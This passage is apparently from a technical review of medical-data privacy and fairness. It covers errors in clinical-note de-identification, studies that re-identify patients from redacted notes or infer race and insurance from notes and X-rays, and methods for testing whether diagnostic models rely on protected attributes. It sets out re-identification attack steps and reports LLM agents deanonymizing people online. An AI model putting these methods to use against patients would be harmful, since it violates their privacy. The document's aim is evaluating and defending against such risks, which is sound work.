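Programs that remove identifiers from clinical notes sometimes remove medical facts by mistake. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrongly removed items from each of several programs. They counted the removals that changed clinically relevant information, such as a medication, a test result or the patient's history. Multiplying the share of such removals by the number of non-identifying words a program removed gives a rough total for that program.

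| Notes | Program | Harmless words removed | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 430 |
| | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 22 | 810 |
| | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 830 |
| 2,000 discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 25,300 |
| | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 27,900 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 8,700 |

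The problem is not unique to large language models, since it also affects Deidentify and ClinicalBERT, which are or include trained taggers. On the referral letters, a larger share of Llama 3.3's errors were clinically relevant than of any other program's, but it probably made the fewest such errors because it made far fewer errors overall. The other programs' errors on these letters may have included many doctors' names, which the team had decided to keep. On the discharge summaries, Llama 3.3 removed about 13 clinically relevant words per note and ClinicalBERT about four, though ClinicalBERT had an advantage because it had already been trained on notes from the same collection. For every program, physicians rated most of the clinically relevant changes as serious.

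An automatic check of the referral letters found that about 95% of the text kept its clinical meaning, with little difference between programs. Individual letters could still be missing a drug or test result.

A language model that rewrites the whole note can also change text that isn't an identifier. DeidSharp avoids this by asking the model only for a list of identifiers. It looks up each one in the original note, ignores any that aren't there, and makes the replacements itself. The model can still list a diagnosis as a name by mistake.

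## What correctly redacted notes still reveal

Suppose the hospital removes every identifier from Ms Carter's notes. The notes still describe a 58-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, along with her other illnesses, her treatment and perhaps her job or church. From these details, a model trained on other patients' notes may be able to estimate where she lives, how she is insured and what race the hospital recorded for her. An attacker could then compare those estimates with a list of named patients.

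### How identity reaches the text

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the graph, a patient's identity, which includes her address and occupation, affects three kinds of information, all of which affect what the clinician writes.

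| Information | Example | In the redacted note |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Birth date, ZIP code | Removed |
| Medical | Pregnancy | Kept |
| Incidental | A hobby | Kept |

Deleting the ZIP code cuts the direct arrow from the ZIP code to the text. Two indirect paths remain:

- text ← medical information ← identity → ZIP code
- text ← incidental details ← identity → ZIP code

Even after a patient's ZIP code is redacted, the rest of the note is correlated with it, because both depend on who the patient is. In the researchers' example, a note says the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, but her birth date and ZIP code are blanked out. A reader can still infer that she is a woman of childbearing age and guess that she lives in a wealthy area.

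Jiang and colleagues argue that perfect de-identification is impossible because the medical information that can identify patients is also the reason for sharing the notes. This is a good argument about the medical path. The incidental path is easier to weaken, since a hospital can often delete a mention of a patient's hobby without losing anything a researcher needs. The graph doesn't show how strong either path is, so measuring that takes an experiment.

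### Predicting a patient's borough

The team collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with the rule-based program Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict six attributes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They split the data by patient and kept 10% for testing.

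The model predicted all six attributes better than chance, even with only 1,000 training examples. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor allows notes to keep words such as "she" and "pregnant". Notes can also keep the year and the type of insurance. Predicting the borough is a better test, because Safe Harbor requires removing places smaller than a state.

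| What the model received | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| Redacted note | 0.784 |
| Full note | 0.828 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the risk comes from content hospitals consider safe to share. But the gap would also be small if the original notes rarely mentioned where patients lived. An address would reveal the borough, yet the model scored only 0.828 with the full notes, so either most notes contained no address or the model failed to use it.

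Identifiers that Philter missed, such as the name of a local clinic, may also have contributed to the score for redacted notes. The researchers did not report checking for these, and in Burkin's tests Philter missed 8.5% of the identifiers in nursing notes. NYU Langone also has three locations, and if staff at each one write in their own style, the model could recognise the location from the writing and guess a nearby borough, much as an X-ray model can recognise a hospital by its metal letter R.

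The diagnosis alone was only a weak clue. A redacted note also contains symptoms, test results and treatments, so the rise from 0.586 to 0.784 does not isolate the effect of incidental details such as hobbies.

A hospital could tell some of these explanations apart using its own notes. Staff would read a sample of the notes for which the model predicted the borough most confidently, add any leftover place names to the redaction rules, and retrain the model. If the AUC barely changed, missed place names would be an unlikely explanation.

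### From six attributes to one patient

The team then used the predictions to look for individual patients:

1. Predict the six attributes from a redacted note.
2. Find everyone on a list of patients who matches the predictions.
3. Pick one of them at random.

The chance of picking the right patient is:

P(re-identification) = P(the group includes the patient) × 1 / (size of the group)

For example, if the group has 50 members and includes the right patient 17% of the time, the chance of picking that patient is 0.17 × 1/50 = 0.34%. The attacker can also accept the two most likely boroughs instead of one. If this raises the 17% to 25% but doubles the group to 100, the chance falls to 0.25%.

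Jiang and colleagues tried every number of accepted answers for each attribute, or 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations. The best combination gave a 0.34% chance of re-identification, about 37 times better than guessing the most common answers, which gave at most 0.0091%. Even so, the attacker would name about 293 wrong patients for each right one, and the method would give no way to tell which was right.

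The 0.34% is also approximate because the team's formula for the first factor multiplies the success rates for the six attributes. Multiplying them is exact only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely for attributes as closely related as income and insurance.

### The attacker's list

The calculation assumes that the attacker has a list of all the patients that gives all six attributes for each, including when each note was written. A voter register would provide names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not insurance or the dates of hospital visits. The hospital or an insurer would have this information, as would someone who stole their records. The attacker would also need redacted notes with known attributes to train the model, for which the researchers used the hospital's own notes.

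The six attributes are meant to stand in for sex, birth date and ZIP code, which together are known to identify many Americans. But the date of a note is a poor substitute for a birth date because it changes with every visit.

The length of the list matters too. The attack covered about 17,000 test patients, and the result for guessing suggests that the list contained only those patients. Suppose a guess matches a share *s* of a list of *N* patients. The group then has *sN* members and includes the right patient with a probability of about *s*, so the chance of picking that patient is:

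s × 1/(sN) = 1/N

For a list of 17,000 this is 0.0059%, fairly close to the reported maximum of 0.0091%. For all 170,283 patients it would be 0.0006%.

If the list were ten times longer with the same mix of patients, the model's predictions would be just as accurate, but every group would be ten times larger. The chance of re-identification would fall from 0.34% to 0.034%. An attacker who tried to identify everyone on the list would expect to identify about 58 patients either way (0.34% of 17,000, or 0.034% of 170,000).

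Jiang and colleagues instead apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and conclude that over 800,000 people could be exposed. That would be right only if the attacker had more than 16,000 separate lists of 17,000 patients each and knew which list each note belonged to. Their estimate of about 170 people in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of roughly 51,000 hospital patients, has the same problem.

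The average can also hide large differences between patients. If only one patient has a particular combination of the six attributes, the model identifies her whenever it predicts all six correctly.

### What an attacker might already know

The researchers reply that 0.34% is conservative, because a real attacker would not pick at random from the group. The attacker could narrow the group down with social media or leaked records, or have an AI agent search the web.

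*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulates how quickly added details narrow down who a patient could be. In the simulation, a doctor describes a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time, without ever giving a Safe Harbor identifier. The details include age by decade, sex, marital status, main diagnosis and main medication. The team counted how many of 133,262 artificial patients matched each description. After up to 11 details, 79.9% of the patients were in groups of fewer than five, and 64.6% were unique. The number of matching patients typically fell below five after seven details.

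A redacted note states many of these details. An attacker whose list included diagnoses and medications could therefore identify patients much more reliably than one who had to predict six attributes. But the simulation assumes a complete, error-free list, and the groups would be larger in a larger population.

Web search can replace the list if the patient has published enough about herself. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with internet access identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from their pseudonymous profiles and posts. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about work, based on public information about real people. The five best models each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The researchers then took a sample of interviews in which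 models had identified the person and masked named entities, such as people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

Everyone in that dataset had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves, so they were unusually easy to find. When Wen and Li tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they verified only 43 matches (3.4%), though they had no list of true identities to check against. Neither study used clinical notes. Many patients have never written about their illness online, but a patient who has blogged about a rare operation could be as easy to find as those Reddit users.

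### Race in nursing notes

Inferring an attribute can cause harm even if nobody identifies the patient, because a model may treat patients differently based on it. Adam, Yang and colleagues had already shown in *Write It Like You See It* (2022) that redacted notes contain clues to race. They used nursing notes for 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston dataset, and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. All had reported their race as Black or White.

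The team deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", and removed neighbourhoods and area codes from the New York notes. Their best model, which counted the words in all of a patient's notes, still predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

Some clues were medical. "Sickle" predicted that a patient was Black, because sickle cell disease is more common in Black people. Others were social, such as "kosher" and "Russian", which predicted that a patient was White. "Reddened" and "bruising" also predicted White patients, although these problems should not be rarer in Black patients. Nurses may be missing them on darker skin, but the notes aren't enough to confirm that. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

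Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race reduced the Boston AUC only to 0.73, so a longer list of banned words would not solve the problem.

The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from each of ten notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that a doctor checking a model's work would probably not notice that it was using race.

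This does not show that the model was better than the doctors on the same notes. The team chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so its accuracy on the ten would have been about 50%. The best model was also given all of a patient's notes, while the doctors saw one.

The team ran a simulation to test whether the clues left in redacted notes could affect treatment. They used real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly assigned an invented condition to half the patients, and then assigned a simulated treatment to more of the White patients with the condition than the Black patients with it. They trained a model on the condition and the redacted notes to predict which patients were treated.

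When eligible Black patients were treated 10 percentage points less often than eligible White patients (for example, 70% versus 80%), the model recommended treatment for them about 3 points less often. A 30-point gap in treatment led to a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations. Apart from chance, treatment depended only on the condition and race, so the notes could improve the predictions only by revealing race. A model can therefore rely on race even after every mention of it is deleted from the notes. The researchers built the bias in themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens with real treatment decisions.

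The internal features of newer language models also contain clues to race. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 summarise de-identified discharge notes and trained probes to predict the patient's recorded race from the model's internal features. They kept the race field out of the input, though the notes could still mention race. Extra training brought the probes close to chance on the features for the last word of the input, but race remained much easier to predict from the average of the features over all the words. A hospital should therefore test the exact features it stores or shares.

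### Testing redaction with an attack

A hospital can also test its redaction by training a model to identify patients from their redacted notes. In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of model to decide what to remove. Their program masked words in Wikipedia biographies until the model no longer ranked the right person near the top of its list of candidates. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to test existing redaction programs on the notes of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York.

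DIRI uses two neural networks. One turns a redacted note into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a patient's profile, which can include birth date, address, sex, race and record number. The model scores each profile by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, then picks the profile with the highest score. Training raises the scores of notes paired with their own patients' profiles relative to other pairs. The researchers trained a new model for each level of masking and tested it on notes left out of training.

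The redaction program that did best was ClinicalBERT, a trained tagger. These are the results when it masked the words it considered most likely to be identifiers first:

| Share of text masked | Notes matched to the right patient |
|---|---|
| Almost none | About 90% |
| 5% | About 40% |
| Over 20% | 9% |

A hospital that would accept a rate of 1% would therefore have to mask even more of these notes. It could find the right level by repeating the test with more or less masking, but it would have to train a new model each time. The method also requires tens of thousands of notes redacted in the same way.

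The 9% is not comparable with the much lower 0.34% at NYU Langone. DIRI had a list of several thousand patients that could include exact birth dates and addresses. Morris and colleagues also selected notes that contained many of the details in the patient's profile. Selecting these notes and using longer extracts raised accuracy in training from 5% to 90%, so the rate for ordinary notes would probably be lower than 9%.

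The 9% may partly reflect identifiers that ClinicalBERT failed to recognise and left unmasked, so it doesn't measure what perfect redaction leaves behind. The researchers attributed about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes to quasi-identifiers. In one case, only one patient in the database had the age, sex and city mentioned in the note.

A low score doesn't prove that notes are safe either, so the test is better at detecting weak redaction than at confirming good redaction. About half of the lightly masked notes that the model matched to the wrong patient still contained strong identifiers, such as an address, birth date or record number. A person with the same list could easily have found the right patient. The test also counts a note as safe if the model ranks the right patient second.

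### Linked names and inferred attributes

These results are compatible with those of Maier and colleagues, who could link almost none of the replaced names in hospital letters to the right person. Their attack compared the words around a name in different documents, whereas the NYU attack used the whole text to predict facts about the patient. A letter's wording may be too ordinary to link "Ms Hughes" to Ms Carter's other letters, but someone could still use its medical content to predict her age, insurance and borough.

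A better name detector helps against the first attack because it would remove a missed name such as "Carter", but it does little against the second because the diagnosis and treatment would stay in the text.

The more optimistic estimates often leave out the second attack. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) calculate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the program misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it, and that the attacker can get access to the text. The result is close to zero, but the formula assigns zero risk to any note without missed identifiers. Elsewhere in the review, they acknowledge that a rare event, such as release from prison on a known date, can identify someone. This risk is hard to calculate for free text, they explain, because nobody knows which details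 a note contains until someone reads or processes it.

Their stronger argument assumes that researchers work in a secure data environment, where they need approval to see the notes and permission to bring in other data. These restrictions would block the NYU attack at the step where the attacker compares predictions with a list of patients. They would not stop a model trained inside the environment from learning to use race, as in the simulation by Adam and colleagues.

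Ford and colleagues also know of no case of anyone identifying a patient from MIMIC-III, although researchers outside the hospital have used it for years. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone who identified a patient to harm or blackmail her would have little reason to report it.

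## Testing whether a scan reveals a protected attribute

Ms Carter's X-ray, like her notes, may contain clues to her race, age and insurance even after the hospital has removed every identifier. A radiologist could probably tell her sex from her breast tissue, but most radiologists assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. The direct way to test whether a scan reveals an attribute is to train a network to predict that attribute from the scan.

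### How to run the test

1. Collect the attribute for each patient, ideally as the patient reported it.
2. Split the scans by patient into a training set and a test set.
3. Train one network to predict the attribute from the image alone, and another on shuffled labels.
4. Test the network on scans from a different hospital.
5. Predict the attribute without the image, from age, sex, body size and diagnoses, and compare the scores.

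The second hospital matters because, as with diagnosis, a network can score well just by recognising a department or its X-ray machine.

Comparing the network with a model that does not use the image shows whether the network has only detected some other difference between the groups. If a hospital's Black patients are younger on average, a network that only estimated age from the image would predict race better than chance, but no better than a simple model given the patients' ages.

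### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, ran this test on nine collections of scans. The three largest, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University in Atlanta, contained about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. The networks had to classify patients as Asian, Black or White from the chest X-rays, and as Black or White from the other scans. The team left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse.

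| Scan | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | Not tested |

The abstract presents its figures (0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammograms) as evidence that the networks work at other institutions. The chest X-ray results support this well, but the mammogram result does not, because all the mammograms came from Emory.

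Information from the patients' records predicted race much less well:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |

The networks also did well among patients of similar body-mass index (AUC 0.92 to 0.99) and on X-rays with no recorded abnormality (0.91 to 0.95), so differences in weight or recorded disease can't account for most of the result. But when the team trained a network on data with equal rates of disease in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. The team doesn't discuss this result in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may have contributed to the lower AUC.

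These comparisons can only rule out factors the hospital recorded. Body-mass index doesn't measure where a person carries fat, and a short list of diagnoses leaves out most of what a scan shows.

### Why removing one region does not help

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the information by damaging the chest X-rays in various ways.

- **Filtering.** Removing fine detail lowered the AUC substantially only when the images were badly blurred. Removing the broad shapes and keeping fine texture left the AUC high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.
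- **Cropping.** The team divided each image into nine squares. Deleting any one of them made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs, but worse with either than with the complete X-ray.
- **Low resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 × 160 pixels. Even at 4 × 4 pixels, the network did better than chance.
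- **Bone.** Clipping the brightest pixels to hide dense bone left an AUC of about 0.95 for recognising Black patients, although some bone may have remained visible.

The information did not come from a single place, such as the metal letter R, because deleting any one square did not push the AUC towards 0.5, and other squares were informative on their own. Neither fine texture nor broad shape was the only source, because the network could still predict the attribute when either was removed.

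A hospital therefore can't hide a patient's race by covering part of the image, which fits the limited effect of cropping to the lungs. But the tests don't identify the cue. The network could be using different cues in different parts of the image, or a single property of the whole image, such as contrast.

### Pixel brightness

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether brightness alone was enough to identify race. They reduced each of 298,827 X-rays from three US academic centres and MIMIC-CXR to the percentage of pixels with each shade of grey. This removes all shapes, though a larger body can still change the mix of shades. Their best model could tell Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

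That figure probably overstates the effect of race on brightness, because it comes from pooled data. The same kind of model scored 0.66 on images from the three centres alone and 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone. Black patients accounted for about 40% of the images from the three centres but only 18% of those from MIMIC-CXR, so a model could predict race partly from an image's source. Predicting race only from whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would give an AUC of about 0.63 with these proportions.

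Burns and colleagues also trained networks on complete images from one model of X-ray machine at Emory. The networks told Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.99, which stayed the same when the researchers kept the tube voltage and exposure within fixed limits. The networks therefore didn't need differences in these settings. The 0.99 may be somewhat too high, since the researchers describe a random split and don't mention keeping each patient's images together.

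### The view of the chest

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam enters through the back. If the patient can't stand, staff usually take the X-ray from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If one of these views is more common in one racial group than in others, the view becomes a clue to race.

Sutariya and Petersen cite Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) as finding that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to race recognition. View is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Emory test used a portable machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, so most of its X-rays were probably taken from the front, yet the AUC was still 0.99.

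The view can also cause unequal diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lotter reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis, where a model classifies sick patients as healthy, by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. The threshold is the score above which the model reports disease.

Suppose a model uses one threshold for all X-rays and finds 90% of the sick patients who had portable X-rays and 70% of those who had standing ones. Suppose also that 80% of the sick White patients and 40% of the sick Black patients had portable X-rays.

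- White patients found: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%
- Black patients found: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%

If the hospital sets a separate threshold for each view, so that the model finds 80% of the sick patients in that view, the model finds 80% of the sick patients in each group. The hospital can do this without knowing anyone's race. A gap in underdiagnosis can therefore arise even if the model never recognises race.

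### Devices, anatomy and other illnesses

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language and image models to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. They trained a network to recognise race, then compared the X-rays it most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. The descriptions of the White set mentioned implanted ports and the position of breathing tubes, while seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian set emphasised normal findings.

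The evidence from Shen and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that race recognition depends largely on non-biological factors. The White set also had more hernias and overinflated lungs, which are not devices or scanner settings. The tool relies on models trained to describe what radiologists report, so it might miss subtle differences in contrast or bone. The researchers also didn't test whether removing the ports and tubes from the images changed the network's predictions.

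The features that reveal a protected attribute may differ between kinds of scan. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026) separated the anatomy in brain scans from the contrast produced by the scanner. Anatomy alone predicted age, sex and race almost as well as the complete images. Contrast gave a weaker signal that did not carry over to other sites. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicting race focused mainly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart.

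Race was much harder to predict from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos of 99,909 Stanford patients and tested it at Cedars-Sinai. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. At Cedars-Sinai, the patients' other illnesses alone distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62. The team also showed that a network can predict race by recognising sex or age if race is correlated strongly enough with either in the training data.

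Sex and age explain less in chest X-rays. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR images, varying the mix of patients. The AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 as they increased the skew in sex, and to 0.85 as they increased the skew in age. They conclude that race prediction may depend primarily on such confounders. But at the greatest skew in sex, when every White patient in the test set was female and every non-White patient was male, the network still scored 0.87, so most of its performance must have come from something else.

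### How much remains unexplained

It would be wrong to subtract these scores from each other and call the difference unexplained, because several weak cues can add up to a strong prediction. If the cues are independent and equally strong, and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, then:

AUC of *k* cues = Φ(√*k* × Φ⁻¹(AUC of one cue))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take about 24 cues with an AUC of 0.65 each, or six or seven with an AUC of 0.77 each. Real cues overlap, so it would take more. The high AUCs for chest X-rays could therefore come from many small differences in bodies, machines and care, but nobody in these studies has identified enough of them to reproduce the result.

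Researchers have made more progress in finding possible cues to sex in close-up photographs of skin lesions, from which networks predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78 at hospitals not used for training. They first grouped similar-looking photographs and compared the groups that the network most often labelled male with those it most often labelled female. This comparison suggested hair and stickers as cues. They then used an image generator to alter artificial photographs until the network's prediction switched between female and male. The alterations suggested further candidates, including redness and rulers.

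To measure the importance of hair, they gave the test images different weights so that hair was equally common in men and women. If the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.68, the share explained is:

(0.78 − 0.68) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 36%

In the experiment, hair accounted for about 37% of the performance above chance, and all seven cues together for about 44%, so more than half remained unexplained even for an attribute with an obvious visible cue. The method can't separate cues that occur together, so some of the share credited to hair may be due to something correlated with it.

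### Insurance in normal X-rays

In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' insurance type better than chance. Unlike race and sex, which might affect a patient's body, insurance is an administrative fact. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026.

The networks had to distinguish private from public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). The researchers excluded patients aged 65 or over, most of whom have Medicare regardless of income. They kept only frontal X-rays labelled as showing no abnormal findings or medical devices. These exclusions left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert, which the researchers split by patient.

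| Test | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Best network (DenseNet) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MedMamba | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet, White patients only | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet, shuffled labels | 0.51 | Not tested |

Models given only age, race and sex had AUCs of at most 0.59. This result and the one for White patients make it unlikely that race explains most of the signal. As with race, no single region of the image was essential. MedMamba's AUC was still at least 0.65 after deleting one of nine squares, and single squares alone gave AUCs between 0.59 and 0.64.

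The controls leave several explanations open. Chen and colleagues grouped ages into three broad bands, so a network could still gain accuracy by estimating age more precisely. They did not control for body size or other illnesses, and they included both standing and portable views. They also did not report training a network at one hospital and testing it at the other.

The researchers suggest that poverty, stress and poor nutrition leave traces in the body, partly because the strongest result came from a single hospital, which rules out differences between institutions as the cause. However, differences between departments could still explain the result. Zech's team found that a network could tell without error whether a scan came from the wards or the emergency department at Mount Sinai.

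An AUC of 0.70 is too low to establish one patient's insurance. Given one privately and one publicly insured patient, the network ranks them correctly 70% of the time. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, it classifies about 64.5% of each group correctly. About 36% of the MIMIC-CXR test images came from privately insured patients, so 1,000 such images would give roughly these results:

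| | Network's answer: private | Network's answer: public |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance (356) | 230 | 126 |
| Public insurance (644) | 229 | 415 |

The network is right 645 times, compared with 644 for answering "public" every time. Only half of the patients it labels as privately insured have private insurance. Over thousands of patients, a diagnostic model could still gain a little accuracy from such a signal if insurance were correlated with the diagnosis in its training data.

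### How the test can mislead

A low score doesn't show that a scan contains no information about the attribute. In Chen's experiment, the Swin network scored 0.62 on the same MIMIC-CXR images on which DenseNet scored 0.70. Duffy's team scored 0.59 when distinguishing White from non-White patients at Cedars-Sinai using one view of the heart, and 0.71 when they combined four views. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to predict race from 1,296 chest X-rays, which reached an AUC of only 0.66. They suspect that the way the earlier team reused a network trained on other datasets lowered the score.

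The images therefore reveal at least as much as the best score shows. A hospital that finds nothing should try other kinds of network and check whether the score is still rising as the training set grows.

A high score doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses the attribute, because the networks in these experiments were trained specifically to recognise race or insurance. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same point about tissue slides, and adds that unequal performance between groups does not prove that a model uses the attribute.

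Gichoya and colleagues overlook this distinction when they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They did not measure diagnoses and relied on earlier reports of unequal performance, which differences in X-ray view could partly explain. Their experiments show that a chest X-ray contains enough information to predict a patient's recorded race.

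## Testing whether a diagnosis depends on the attribute

If a network that detects pneumothorax relies on race, it could give Ms Carter a different score from a White man with the same collapsed lung. Researchers have four main ways to check for this, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. Freeze the diagnostic network and train a probe to predict the attribute from its features.
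2. Compare the network's errors between groups of otherwise similar patients.
3. Train many versions of the network that encode the attribute to different degrees, and see whether their errors change.
4. Change the attribute or mark in the image, leave the disease as it was, and see whether the output changes.

### Why encoding is not reliance

The last layer of a typical network multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a network that detects fluid around the lungs has only two features. Feature h₁ rises with the amount of fluid, and h₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men.

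score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

If w₂ is zero, a man and a woman with the same amount of fluid get the same score. A probe can still predict sex perfectly, because it learns its own weights and can use h₂. If w₂ is 0.2, every woman's score is 0.2 higher, but the probe gives the same result.

Real networks have a thousand or more features, and each can mix several kinds of information. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) trained probes for race on the features of four networks, using X-rays from CheXpert.

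| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUCs for telling each group from the others. The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in a diagnosis, yet its features predicted race about as well as the disease networks' features did. The team was responding to an early version of the study by Gichoya's group, which had inferred from a successful probe that diagnostic models were likely to use race.

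A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. If the network's score varied with race, a probe could use the network's weights to compute that score and predict race from it. A probe that does no better than chance despite plenty of training data therefore suggests that the score contains little information about race. Such failures may be rare, though. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that three general-purpose image networks encoded sex in CheXpert X-rays, with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00.

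### Comparing errors between groups

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups. The disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 160 | 80 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged by mistake | 80 | 90 |
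| All flagged patients | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |

The model flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B because a larger share of group A is ill. A model that did not use the group would produce the same gap, so the gap is not a sign that the model relies on the group. The difference in illness rates also explains why 33% of flags are wrong in group A and 53% in group B.

Suppose another model has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 85% in group A, but 70% and 94% in group B, so it misses 14% of sick patients in group A and 30% in group B. A model could produce this pattern by detecting which patients belong to group A and raising all their scores. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUC is about 0.93 in each group. The model therefore ranks patients equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold is effectively stricter for group B.

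Differences in severity between the groups could produce the same numbers even if the model doesn't use group membership. Suppose the model finds 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. It also correctly clears 96% of patients with healthy lungs and 76% of those with another lung condition.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases among patients with the disease | 87% | 33% |
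| Other lung conditions among patients without it | 55% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 70% |
| Specificity | 85% | 94% |

A model might diagnose a disease more often in group A because people in that group tend to come to hospital later and in worse health. A hospital can test whether the model relies on the group itself by comparing patients with the same severity, other illnesses, age and type of X-ray. The gap between groups would remain if the model relied on the group, but would disappear if these differences in health explained it.

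Matching can control only for differences the hospital has recorded. A model could also rely on the attribute and still have equal error rates across groups, because a bias against one group could cancel out the effect of that group's more severe disease.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays, both separately and combined. One of the outputs was "no finding", meaning none of the listed diseases, and they measured underdiagnosis as the share of sick patients who received this label.

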